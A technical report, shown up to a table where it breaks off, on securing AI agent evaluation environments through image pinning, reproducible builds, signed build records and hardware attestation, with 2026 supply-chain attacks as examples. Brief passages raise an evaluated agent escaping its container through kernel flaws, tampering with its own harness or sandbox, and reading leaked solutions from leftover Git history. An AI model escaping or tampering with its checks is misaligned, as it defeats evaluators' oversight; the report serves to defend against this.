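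Evaluation software often pins some inputs and leaves others open. Inspect Evals, a collection that UK AISI hosts, pins the dataset in its version of *SWE-bench* to an exact revision because the dataset's maintainers keep changing it. By default, however, it downloads Epoch AI's images under the tag "latest", the only tag they had at release. CoreWeave's guide still did the same in November 2026. Neither guide shows whether Epoch AI has added other tags since, but evaluators can pin the images without them, because every image in a registry has its own digest. This takes some work, because Inspect Evals forms all the image names from one template in which only the task and the processor type vary. A user would have to supply a function that looks up the right digest for each task.

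### What pinning does not prevent

Pinning a component preserves whatever it contained at the time. An evaluator who had pinned one of the backdoored Debian images would have received the backdoor with every download. The FBI's advice to wait about a week before adopting a new release would not have helped either, because the xz backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks.

Pinning an input also keeps out later fixes to it. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, reviewed 56 publications that discuss Docker and found contradictory advice about pinning. Some recommend pinning base images by tag or digest, while others prefer tags that move to newer images because they bring in security updates. A common compromise is to pin everything and have a program regularly propose new pins.

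In agent evaluations, the right balance between pinning and updating depends on the component. An outdated library in a task container without network access is rarely dangerous, and updating it halfway through a comparison of two models could distort the result. But a flaw in the container software or the host's kernel might let the agent escape, so operators should update those promptly and record the version each run used.

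Updates to the images can wait for a planned break between series of evaluations. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified environments, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the limit on how much text a model may process. It gave the benchmark a new version number and re-evaluated key models, and its default chart now leaves out the older scores. The models' scores rose significantly, but Epoch AI changed all three at once, so the rise does not show how much the environments contributed.

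A pinned image can also disappear. Malka and colleagues had the addresses and digests of 3,620 images that GitHub projects had published in 2023, but less than two years later they could download only 1,541 (43%) of them. A digest can't be used to recover an image that nobody has kept, so evaluators need their own copies. Epoch AI's images for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks take up only 30 GiB.

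### Rebuilding an image and comparing the result

A pin can show that an image has not changed since someone chose it, but not that the image really came from the source code its publisher names. To check that, somebody has to build it again:

1. The publisher fixes the source code, the build tools and the instructions, and makes all three available.
2. Someone else follows the instructions on a separate machine.
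3. They compare the digests of the two results.
4. If the digests differ, they compare the images file by file and look for the cause of each difference.

The second build needs its own machine because a compromised build server could make the same change both times.

Dangerzone, an application from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, uses containers to make suspicious documents safe to open. Many of its users are journalists and activists, so its developers want outsiders to be able to check its image. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* describes building a two-line Dockerfile twice, a minute apart. The Dockerfile starts from a Debian image of September 4, 2023, and installs the compiler gcc. For both builds, the developers set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which supplies a fixed time in seconds since the start of 1970, to 1677619260 (21:21 UTC on February 28, 2023). They also used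 an option that put this date on every file, but the two builds still had different digests.

A comparison tool found five files that differed between the builds, four logs and a cache. One log recorded the installation starting at 09:58:37 in the first build and 09:59:38 in the second. SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH changes the dates attached to files, but programs that run during the build still read the real clock, and the installer had logged the real time. Deleting the five files removed these differences. But gcc still came from Debian's live server, so updates to gcc or its dependencies would eventually have changed the image. After the developers switched to the dated archive, every build had the same digest.

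Some differences between builds appear only when the builds run on different days. In the talk *Who's reproducing the reproducible images?*, Dangerzone developer Pyrgiotis (2026) points out that creating a user account writes the current date into a system file, as a number of days since 1970. An image built on January 30, 2026, contains the number 20483, and one built the next day contains 20484. SWE-bench's base image creates an account with almost the same command. Even if its maintainers pinned every package, a rebuild on another day would produce a different digest until they also fixed this date.

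Dangerzone's developers rebuild their example image every night. On February 20, 2025, its digest changed although nobody had edited the Dockerfile. A new version of BuildKit, Docker's build software, had added one field to the image's description. BuildKit's maintainers fixed this after the developers reported it as a bug, and the digest has stayed the same since. Building with Podman instead of Docker produced 847 lines of differences in the comparison tool's output, mostly in the order of the files within a layer. A publisher therefore also has to pin the build software and its version, and Dangerzone now offers a tool that pins BuildKit by digest.

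If honest builds normally differ in hundreds of harmless places, a single malicious change is easy to overlook. Reproducible builds remove those harmless differences, so a checker can treat any difference as a warning.

### How often real images match

Scientific papers often assume that Docker ensures reproducibility. One publication that Malka and colleagues reviewed says that it "guarantees full computational reproducibility". To test this, they searched the logs of GitHub's build service for image builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023 and that they could repeat on their own machines. They reran each of the 5,298 builds they found in a fresh virtual machine, less than two years after the original build. Only 3,836, or 72%, still produced an image. Missing base images explained just 43 of the failures.

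For 1,116 of the new images they could also download the original. None of the pairs had the same digest, partly because none of the projects had set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. The researchers then compared the contents of the files and, for the 1,096 pairs where it was possible, the lists of installed packages. (In version 3.11.4 of a package, 3 is the major version and 11 the minor version.)

| What had to match | Images that matched | Share |
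|---|---|---|
| Contents of every file | 4 | 0.4% |
| Exact version of every package | 70 | 6.4% |
| Major and minor version of every package | 271 | 24.7% |
| Major version of every package | 406 | 37.0% |
| The same packages, in any version | 573 | 52.3% |

In an earlier draft, Malka and colleagues had package lists for fewer pairs and reported 57 exact matches out of 993.

In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Most of these changes were small. When only major and minor versions were counted, fewer than 3% of the packages differed in half of the images. The study did not test whether programs behaved differently in the new images, and many probably behaved the same. But nearly half of the new images had gained or lost at least one package, and a missing package can make a grader reject correct work.

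Malka and colleagues also checked whether projects that followed the usual advice had better results. A set of 22 rules on matters such as pinning, temporary files and unnecessary packages explained only 12% of the variation in how many packages had changed, and 5% of the variation in whether an image still built. Matches even appeared slightly less likely when some pinning rules were followed. Pinning may still be useful, because the rules check only whether a Dockerfile gives versions for the packages it names, and those packages can bring in others whose versions nobody has fixed. The base image may also change while its tag stays the same, which the researchers mention as a possible explanation. They do not claim that any of the rules causes better or worse results.

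Docker's official images, which experienced maintainers write, did better on the simplest measure. Of 121 Dockerfiles from October 2023, 106 still built, or 88%.

In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) built each image twice in a row with the same software, which removed most of the effect of time. The sample was 2,000 GitHub repositories, drawn from 19,262 with at least five stars (a rough measure of popularity) and a Dockerfile changed in 2024. Solarin chose one Dockerfile per repository, and 1,123 of them (56%) produced an image. The rest failed for reasons including build errors, inaccessible repositories and timeouts.

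Only 30 of the 1,123 images (2.7%) had the same digest in both builds. For the others, Solarin set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to the date of the latest commit and had the build software rewrite the files' timestamps. This made another 209 images (18.6%) match, while the remaining 884 (78.7%) still differed. Solarin grouped the reasons for the differences using 954 detailed comparisons, most of which showed more than one cause.

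| Cause | Share of comparisons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and other information about files | 100% | time of last change |
| Order or formatting | 78% | order of files in a folder |
| System logs | 43% | apt's record of an installation |
| Caches and databases | 37% | font cache |
| Compiled files | 20% | Python bytecode |
| Files specific to the application | 13% | generated reports, downloaded models |
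| Random data | 9% | |
| Package manager's records | 6% | |

Developers can remove many of these differences themselves. Solarin advises them to install system packages in a single step without optional extras, delete caches and logs, and pin the base image and packages. In one example, two builds of a three-line Dockerfile differ at first but match once Solarin pins the base image by digest, sets SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH and specifies an exact version of the web framework Flask. However, the example does not pin the packages that Flask depends on, so a build a month later could still differ.

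The same limitation applies to the whole study. Package servers change little between two consecutive builds, so the test could rarely detect version changes that happen over time. The 21.3% of images that matched, with or without the changed settings, therefore probably overstates how many would match if rebuilt months later on another machine.

When a rebuilt image does not match the original, comparing the two layer by layer can still leave an evaluator much less to inspect. Solarin rebuilt an official image for the programming language Go from its published Dockerfile, and the digest differed from the one on Docker Hub. But three of the image's five layers were identical, including the Alpine Linux base and the 60 MB layer with the Go software itself. The other two differed in size by nine bytes and two bytes, which Solarin attributes to timestamps and similar details.

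### Nix, Guix and Debian

The package managers Nix and Guix avoid many of these problems by design. *Lila* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring Nix builds, explains that they treat a package as a function of its declared inputs. Before building a package, Nix writes a recipe that specifies the source, the tools and all the dependencies, and identifies it by a hash. A new version of any dependency changes the hash, so a recipe cannot pick up an update unnoticed, as SWE-bench's scripts can. Nix's collection contains more than 80,000 packages.

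The hash identifies the recipe, not the finished program, so two machines can follow the same recipe and get different files, for example because a compiler records the time. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), by the same three researchers as the Docker study, measured how often this happens. More than 99% of Nix packages could still be built, and about 90.6% came out bit-for-bit identical. The packages on NixOS's minimal installation disk, which the project monitors for reproducibility, were reproducible considerably more often than the rest. The study covered only Nix, so its figures may not hold for Guix.

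A benchmark could use Nix without giving up Docker, because Nix can produce images that Docker runs. However, the benchmark's maintainers would have to write new build instructions for every task, and old Python packages might be hard to include.

Debian started from ordinary packages and has spent more than a decade removing differences between builds. Since 2017 its policy has been that packages should build reproducibly. In May 2026 the release team announced that new packages that cannot be reproduced, and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible, may no longer enter "testing", the collection that becomes the next release (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers added in a follow-up message that maintainers can ask for exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

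*reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) describes how Debian checks whether its packages can be reproduced. Each official build leaves a file listing the exact versions of the tools and packages it used. A separate machine recreates this environment, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the one Debian distributes. In May 2026, 97.2% of the x86-64 packages in the next release matched, as did 98.3% of the packages that work on any processor. For the current release, the figures were 95.6% and 91.7%. Levsen, who works on the system, encourages other people to run their own checking machines so that they don't have to put all their trust in Levsen.

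These percentages are not directly comparable with those for Docker images, because an image contains many packages and a single difference changes its digest. If 2.8% of packages fail to match, an image with 200 packages will include, on average, five or six that nobody has been able to verify by rebuilding. Debian's results also do not apply to SWE-bench's images, because those use Ubuntu, which takes most of its source code from Debian but compiles it separately.

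When Dangerzone's developers rebuild their example image, they download the same compiled copy of gcc from Debian's archive each time. A match shows that nobody tampered with the image while assembling it, but not that this copy of gcc corresponds to its source code. Debian's checks test that correspondence, so an evaluator who wants to connect a whole image to its source code needs both kinds of rebuild.

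### A compiler shared by both builds

Even together, the two checks can miss a change if both builds use the same altered compiler. Honest people on separate machines who used a compiler like the one Ken Thompson described would all build the same compromised program, and their digests would match.

Diverse double-compiling, a method that the computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed in the 2000s, addresses this with a second compiler. Suppose A is the suspect compiler and its publisher provides the source code, S. The checker also needs T, a compiler that other people developed separately.

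1. The checker compiles S with T. The result, B, is a working compiler. Its machine code differs from A's because T translates programs in its own way. But A and B both come from S, so they should translate any given program identically.
2. The checker compiles S again, once with A and once with B.
3. The two results should be identical, bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's hidden changes, it will add them to its result and B will not, so the results will differ.

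The checker doesn't have to trust T completely. T can be slow or faulty, as long as it compiles S correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden changes as A. To escape detection, an attacker would have had to alter both compilers in matching ways. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted.

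The method works only if the compiler gives the same output every time, which is one reason reproducible builds matter here. It also detects only changes that don't appear in the source code. The fault in Google's XLA compiler that affected Claude in 2025 was an ordinary mistake. If a mistake like that is in the compiler's published source code, both results will contain it and will still match.

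Bootstrappable builds reduce how much compiled software one has to accept without checking. The builder starts from a program so small that a person can read its machine code. This program builds a slightly more capable tool from source, which builds the next, and so on until the chain reaches a modern compiler. In 2023 the Guix project announced that its packages could be traced back to a 357-byte program. The builder still has to trust the processor, the operating system and the software that runs the chain, but no longer has to start from an old compiler of unknown history.

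Few evaluators will run these checks themselves, and the incidents of 2026 give them little reason to, since none involved an altered compiler. They can instead choose a base system whose developers run the checks.

### Repeatable runs and verified contents

Most evaluators only need to run the same environment twice, and they can do that by storing the image and recording its digest. Two laboratories that use the same stored images get the same packages, including any faulty ones. The memory limit, the host's kernel and the servers that run the model can still differ between runs, and each can change a score.

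Rebuilding adds evidence about where the contents came from. It can reveal that a build server altered an image, or that someone used a registry account to upload a different one. For the malicious KICS images, a checker would have found no matching source release to build from. Rebuilding can also reveal honest mistakes, such as the leftover Git history that appeared only in SWE-PolyBench images built from the benchmark's build files.

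Reproducible builds would not have helped with SWE-bench's leaked solutions, because the official scripts put the repository's later history into the image and a faithful rebuild would have included it again. The xz backdoor could also have passed a reproducibility check, since it arrived in the release that Debian used as its source.

How closely two images must match depends on what the evaluator is checking for. Comparing package names and versions is often enough to find accidental changes, and it takes minutes and ignores differences in logs and caches. An attacker can alter a file without changing any version number, so a check for tampering has to compare the contents of every file.

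The SWE-bench images now in use cannot be fully checked, because Epoch AI's public images do not come with a record of what the package servers offered when it built them. Someone could write new, fully pinned build instructions, but the resulting images would differ from the old ones, so scores from the two sets would not be strictly comparable until the models were rerun. A new version of the benchmark, such as Epoch AI's in February 2026, would be a good time to switch, since the evaluator has to rerun the main models anyway.

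The extra work of making a build reproducible is easiest to justify when a score has consequences, for example when a developer uses it to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. For a routine comparison of coding agents, storing the image and recording its digest removes the most common source of drift and takes some disk space.

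## Signed records of how an image was built

A recorded digest does not show who made an image. An evaluator who takes the digest from the same registry as the image gains little, because an intruder in that registry could replace both. Publishers can partly solve these problems by signing their images.

### From a signature to a build record

A publisher signs an image by using a private key to turn the image's digest into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one. An evaluator needs just one authentic copy of the public key to check every image the publisher signs, whereas pinning requires a trustworthy digest for each image.

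A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved an image's exact contents, but it doesn't show whether the publisher built the image from the public scripts or on a laptop with undocumented fixes. A build attestation is a signed statement of which builder produced an artifact and from which inputs. It usually comes from the build service rather than the developer.

Many build services write these statements in the format of in-toto, an open-source project for recording the steps of software production. They often describe the details of the build in a second format, from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering. A shortened statement for one task in an imaginary benchmark, ExampleBench, might contain the following.

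| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| subject: name | examplebench/task-17 | names the image for human readers |
| subject: digest | sha256:4be1… | identifies the exact contents |
| predicateType | SLSA provenance, version 1 | specifies the format of the remaining fields |
| buildType | container build from a workflow file | defines what the parameters mean |
| externalParameters | repository examplebench/images, branch main, Dockerfile for task 17 | lists what the person who started the build could choose |
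| resolvedDependencies | commit 9c02…, Ubuntu base image sha256:a71d… | lists what the build fetched |
| builder: id | the hosted build service | identifies who ran the build and made the record |
| metadata | run number, start and end times | helps an investigator find the build's logs |

The list of inputs is often incomplete. SLSA requires only a "best effort" to make it complete, even at its highest level, and allows builds to use the network. The record for task 17 could list the commit and the base image but omit the asgiref version that pip installed that day. A benchmark therefore still needs lock files. SLSA levels also apply to an image separately from the packages inside it, so an image with an excellent record can contain a package with no record.

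### Checking the record before a run

The evaluator first writes a policy. For ExampleBench it might require that images come from the hosted build service, from the repository examplebench/images and from its main branch. Before each run, the harness then does the following:

1. It looks up the image's digest and downloads the image and its statement.
2. It checks the signature on the statement, and that the signer is one the policy allows.
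3. It compares the digest in the statement with the digest of the image.
4. It compares the builder, repository, branch and base image with the policy.
5. If everything matches, it starts the container by digest. Otherwise it refuses to start and logs the reason.

A missing statement has to count as a failure, or an attacker could pass the check by leaving the statement out. Starting the container by digest also matters, because a tag could be changed to point to a different image between the check and the start.

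This procedure would have stopped some of the attacks of 2026. The malicious KICS images would have failed step 4, because their build record named the wrong repository. In May, attackers uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package for Python, directly to PyPI within 35 minutes. Kurmi (2026), who analyzed the attack for the security company StepSecurity, found no build run for any of them in Microsoft's repository. A user who required a build record from that repository would have rejected all three.

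Writing a policy for every package is tedious, and PyPI's documentation describes a shortcut. A user can accept the first identity that signs for a project and investigate if a later release comes from a different identity or has no attestation. This fails if the first release was already malicious. Python's standard lock file format, pylock.toml, can store attestation data for the same purpose. According to snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, people using such a file would notice a release uploaded outside the project's usual process.

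### Sigstore's short-lived keys

Private keys are a burden because their owners have to guard them for years and replace them if they are stolen. PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system in which developers manage their own keys. When PyPI (2024) reviewed those signatures, it found that neither the registry nor its users could verify many of them.

PyPI now relies on Sigstore, an open-source signing service that doesn't require developers to keep a permanent key. During a build, the build service issues a token that identifies the repository and the workflow. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a new key to that repository and workflow for about ten minutes. The signing program uses the key once and discards it. Sigstore then enters the signature and certificate in a public log that only allows additions, and the entry's timestamp later proves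 that the certificate was valid at signing.

An evaluator who checks the signature on task 17 therefore does not need a public key from ExampleBench. The policy specifies the identity to expect, such as the release workflow in examplebench/images, and the checking program relies on Sigstore to have verified it. The log can't prevent someone from misusing that identity, but ExampleBench's maintainers could detect misuse by watching the log for signatures they did not make. PyPI says the log helps against compromises of both the registry and the projects.

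*Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that worked on the feature with PyPI, explains that attestations had to be on by default and that Sigstore made this possible by avoiding the problems of managing keys. Early on, the Sigstore project counted more than 20,000 attestations on PyPI, and just over 5% of the top 360 projects were publishing them.

PyPI verifies an attestation when the project uploads it. This check does not protect users from an attacker who later takes over the registry, unless their own software verifies the attestation again. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested 25 package managers against a simulated registry that inserted malicious code into popular packages. The simulated attacker controlled the registry's public servers but not its private signing keys.

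| Does the package manager verify signatures? | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, by default | 1 | Go |
| After extra configuration | 6 | npm, Maven |
| Verification missing or incomplete | 9 | pip, Poetry, uv |
| No signatures available | 9 | conda, Cargo |

Hashes in a lock file would also have exposed the altered packages, but pip and conda, which SWE-bench's build scripts use, check hashes only if the developer takes extra steps. Poetry and uv check them whenever a lock file is present. A benchmark's maintainers could therefore have a lock file and still install an altered package if they use pip or conda without those steps.

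### What the SLSA levels require

A build record is only as trustworthy as the service that produced it. The *Build* track of SLSA 1.2, the current version, grades build services and the records they produce.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | nothing | nothing | everything |
| Build L1 | a record of how the build ran, possibly unsigned or incomplete | mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit | anyone can forge the record |
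| Build L2 | a hosted service generates and signs the record | changes after the build, such as a replaced image in a registry | one build may influence another or reach the signing credentials |
| Build L3 | the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from them | changes during the build, for example by other users of the service | malicious source code, unsafe build instructions, bad dependencies |

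The record identifies the builder, but the evaluator must check separately which SLSA level that builder meets. Under SLSA, build services should undergo regular assessments and publish the results, though a small team may use a service that certifies itself.

The Build track assumes that the machine running the build is sound. SLSA's draft Build Environment track would add evidence about that machine. Its first level requires a signed build record for the image in which the build runs. The second requires the host to measure the image as it boots and compare the result with known good values. The third adds a report signed by hardware, so that users no longer have to trust all of the cloud provider's software. The track was still in SLSA's working draft in May 2026, and SLSA warns that it may change or discard the text at any time.

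Even the third level would not detect a compiler like Ken Thompson's, because the track treats the software that ships with the build image as trusted. If the compiler had already been altered when the publisher recorded the good values, it would match them.

### Valid records on malicious releases

In 2026 attackers repeatedly published malicious packages with valid build records. The known cases come from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, but an image with a valid build record can be malicious too.

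On May 11 attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026) explains that the attackers' code ran inside TanStack's release process and signed with its real identity. The signed build records named the correct repository, workflow and builder, and nobody could have told them apart from the records of legitimate releases.

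Three weeks later, someone used a compromised GitHub account to put malicious code into 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the packages together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week and carried valid SLSA provenance. The attacker had bypassed code review, and the build service accurately recorded what it had built. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says that none of the company's products contained the compromised versions.

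Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the same thing happening to ten versions of a code generator in August. The case closest to agent evaluations came in September and involved dforge-mcp, an MCP server, which is a program that lets AI agents use outside tools. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports CloudSEK's finding that a malicious version was the latest one for almost 36 minutes. The malicious code ran when the server started, not when someone installed it. If a benchmark image had included this version, the code would have run each time the harness started the agent's tools. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attackers had compromised any organization this way.

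CloudSEK summed up the limitation: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." PyPI's documentation likewise says that its attestations prove a file came unmodified from a certain identity, but users must decide whether to trust that identity.

The records still helped after the attack. Sigstore's log shows which commit the attacker built the malicious dforge-mcp release from. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that attestations also let responders audit the earlier attack on Ultralytics, a PyPI project. An evaluator who keeps the build records of all images could search them for a commit later found to be malicious, if the records list it.

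### How SLSA and the registries responded

After the TanStack attack, several reports said that the malicious packages had Build L3 attestations. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance meets only L2. It argues that an L3 service would have prevented the attack, which depended on one build influencing a later one and on a build reaching the signing identity. L3 forbids both, so the argument is sound for TanStack. But L3 would not have helped Red Hat or dforge-mcp, where the attackers changed the source code, because an L3 service would have built the attackers' commits and signed accurate records of them.

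SLSA also says this, and recommends combining build records with evidence about the source. Version 1.2 adds a Source Track, which can record whether a commit met the project's review requirements. A policy could then reject an image built from unreviewed code. Such a policy would probably have blocked the Red Hat releases. It is harder to apply to the many small packages that have only one maintainer and nobody else to review the code.

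Moving to L3 also shifts trust to another party. On GitHub, a project currently reaches L3 by replacing its own build workflow with a shared one, which means trusting whoever controls the shared workflow. SLSA also suggests a simpler safeguard, an alert for packages published by failed build runs. The runs that published the malicious TanStack packages had ended with the status "failed", so such an alert could have revealed the attack within minutes.

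GitHub, which operates npm, described its own changes in July 2026. They include:

- an optional approval step, in which a person has to confirm a release with a second factor before npm publishes it;
- limits on how less trusted build runs can alter the storage they share with release runs;
- a 72-hour freeze on publishing from high-impact accounts after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code;
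- a version of npm that no longer runs packages' installation scripts by default;
- a three-day wait before GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, proposes a new release, except for security updates.

The September attack came after these changes and shows which of them matter most when the source itself is malicious. Blocking installation scripts would not have stopped the code, because it ran only when the server started. The approval step might have stopped the malicious version, but only if the maintainer had turned it on and the attacker could not give the approval. A three-day wait would have protected users, since the malicious version was the latest release for less than an hour.

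### Build records compared with rebuilding

Before starting an image, a harness can check its build record in moments. This works even if the image is not reproducible, and most are not. Rebuilding the image takes far more work, but it removes the need to trust the original builder. The two methods also catch different attacks.

| Case in 2026 | Record from the expected builder and repository? | Rebuild from the project's source |
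|---|---|---|
| KICS images | no, the record named another repository | not possible, no matching source release |
| durabletask | no, the repository had no build run | not possible, no matching source release |
| TanStack | yes | would differ from the published packages |
| Red Hat | yes | would contain the same malicious code |
| dforge-mcp | yes | would contain the same malicious code |

The table's entry for TanStack is based on the assumption that the rebuild happens on separate infrastructure. For Red Hat and dforge-mcp, the rebuild would start from the attacker's commit, so only reviewing the source, or waiting long enough for someone else to find the problem, would have helped.

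The methods can also work together. SLSA allows a build service to create the record after the fact, through a reproducible build. An independent rebuilder can therefore sign a statement that it got the same result, and evaluators can check that statement as easily as any other. Go works similarly. A public server assembles each package from source in a way others can repeat, and a checksum database ensures that everyone requesting a given version gets the same file.

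This combination is not available for trained models. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that repeating a training run does not produce bit-for-bit identical weights, so comparing hashes cannot confirm that a model came from the process its attestation describes. They also argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent how an AI model descends from many datasets and earlier models at different organizations. A developer could sign a list of the environment images used in training, which would help after a breach at a supplier, but an outsider could not verify the list by repeating the training.

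### What benchmark publishers record

An attestation is tied to an image's digest, so an evaluator who did not record the digest cannot later match a score to a build record, even if the publisher provides one. By default, SWE-bench's harness, SWE-smith, SWE-rebench V2 and Inspect Evals identify images by name or tag rather than by digest.

*Epoch AI implementation of SWE-Bench*, code by tadamcz last updated in May 2025, saves each image's name with the task but not its digest. In a comment next to that line, the programmer wrote that they would have liked to save the digest too, but thought it better to do so in Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, because Inspect downloads the image. This is reasonable, since the program that downloads an image can record exactly what it received. But it means that a benchmark's own code may contain no digest unless the underlying software supplies one.

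Epoch AI could sign its existing SWE-bench images today. Users could then detect a later replacement, but they still wouldn't know what went into the images. Only the service that built the images could have produced a trustworthy build record, since nobody can now reproduce them exactly. For a new version of the benchmark, the maintainers could build the images on a hosted service that signs its build records, which is most of what Build L2 requires.

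SLSA defines a verification summary, in which one trusted party checks the records and signs the result. An institute that runs SWE-bench Verified could publish these summaries for all 500 images, along with the policy it applied. Other laboratories would then need to check only the institute's signatures and the digests of their own copies, instead of hundreds of records, though any mistake in the institute's policy would affect them too.

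## Hardware attestation of running environments and evaluation results

An institute's signature on an image shows that the image passed a check, but not that a laboratory ran it. The laboratory could verify one image and start another, or start the right image on a machine with an altered kernel. A build record can't rule this out, because it covers only the build. The hardware reports in SLSA's draft track likewise concern the machine that builds an image, not the machines that later run it. Hardware attestation provides some of the missing evidence. The processor signs a report of the software that a machine has loaded, and someone elsewhere can check the report.

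### How a machine proves what it has loaded

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines this way, and NVIDIA's H100 GPU can extend the protection to AI computations. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key it creates at every start, so the server's operators should be unable to read it.

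Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software the TEE contains. Suppose a laboratory runs task 17 of the imaginary ExampleBench in a TEE, and an auditor wants to check the machine:

1. As the machine starts, each component computes the hash of the next one before handing over control. The hardware adds each hash to a register, a small store that software can extend but not overwrite.
2. The auditor sends the machine a new random number.
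3. The hardware signs the register's value and the random number with a key that only this chip holds.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the register with the expected value. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
5. If everything matches, the auditor sends the test data, encrypted so that only this TEE can read it.

The rule for updating the register is

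new = H(old ∥ H(component)),

where H is a hash function and ∥ joins two values. Starting from zero, four components give

R₁ = H(0 ∥ H(firmware))
R₂ = H(R₁ ∥ H(kernel))
R₃ = H(R₂ ∥ H(container software))
R₄ = H(R₃ ∥ H(task-17 image)).

An altered kernel changes R₂, and therefore R₃ and R₄. Because the kernel's hash enters the register before the kernel runs, concealing the change would require a further input that produces exactly the expected R₄. Finding such an input is practically impossible with a good hash function.

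### Where the expected value comes from

If the auditor gets the expected value from the laboratory, a match shows only that the machine runs whatever the laboratory chose. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) therefore want every layer to have a reproducible build, so that anyone can calculate the value independently. One person can then expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. The processor's firmware is an exception because its source code is secret. The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, but can reject firmware versions older than a chosen one.

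Rebuilds by Malka and colleagues showed that few existing Docker images meet this standard. An auditor can instead take the expected value from a signed build record or from an institute's own build, but then has to trust whoever produced it. For today's SWE-bench images, attestation could confirm that a laboratory ran exactly the images Epoch AI published, but not how Epoch AI built them. The list of expected values also has to be current (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026).

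The register describes the software as it was loaded. If the image includes a remote login service, an administrator can log in afterward and change a program in memory without changing the register. Trask and colleagues remove such services for this reason. They also speculate that a TEE would stop immediately if a model tampered with its own harness or sandbox, because the hash would no longer match. The mechanism they describe would not do this by itself, because it takes the hashes during loading. The TEE would need software that keeps measuring after loading and can distinguish tampering from the packages and files that agents normally add during a task.

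### Binding a score to what produced it

On its own, a report about the machine contains no information about a score. To connect the two, the software in the TEE can add its own data to the report before the hardware signs it. For an agent evaluation, this data should cover five items.

| Item | What it should include | What could change unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment image | files, packages, tools | a package version, or a leftover solution |
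| Harness | grader, prompts, memory and time limits | a more lenient grader or a higher memory limit |
| Test data | tasks, tests, reference answers | an easier selection of tasks |
| Model weights | also the sampling settings and the software that runs the model | the model itself |
| Transcript | every command, tool output and model response | how the agent reached its answer |

The harness could hash each item and put the single value

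H(image ∥ harness ∥ data ∥ weights ∥ transcript ∥ score)

into the report, where each name stands for that item's hash. Someone who later receives the items can recompute the value. If the TEE and its software worked correctly, the reader can conclude that this model produced this transcript in this environment, and that this grader gave it this score.

A reader cannot conclude from attestation that a score is valid. If a SWE-bench run had been attested with the leftover Git history still in the environment, its attestation report would have been flawless. The transcript would have let a reader see the agent looking up the fix, which is a good reason to include it.

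Attestation also does not reveal how many times a laboratory ran the evaluation. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, about the lowest that Bjarnason and colleagues found, the best of ten runs will be about 2.3 points too high on average, but its attestation will still be genuine. Trask and colleagues cite a related case in which a leading laboratory tested 27 private model variants on the public ranking Chatbot Arena and published the best result. A public log could expose this practice if the harness had to register every run before starting it.

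The weights are the hardest item to include in an attestation, because most outside evaluators reach the model over the internet. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that Google and Amazon both sell TEEs but do not offer attested inference through their model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with its responses, meant to indicate changes in the system behind a model name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 observations of this fingerprint across six model names over two months. None of the names was stable enough to identify one system, even those of dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. Even if a score for such a model is correct, a later reader cannot tell which system produced it.

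### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that binds most of these items together. Their design has three steps:

1. The developer can compress the model inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. This step is optional, for models too large for the TEE that runs the audit.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights to a new TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the result. Neither party sees the other's material.
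3. A user's later conversation with the model also runs in a TEE, which confirms for each response that it came from the audited model.

The audit code outputs only one combined result, so the attestation does not cover individual answers. A combined result may be enough for multiple-choice questions, but an agent evaluation would also need the transcript.

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran on four CPU cores in a compressed 4-bit version. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarization and toxic conversations.

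| | In the enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
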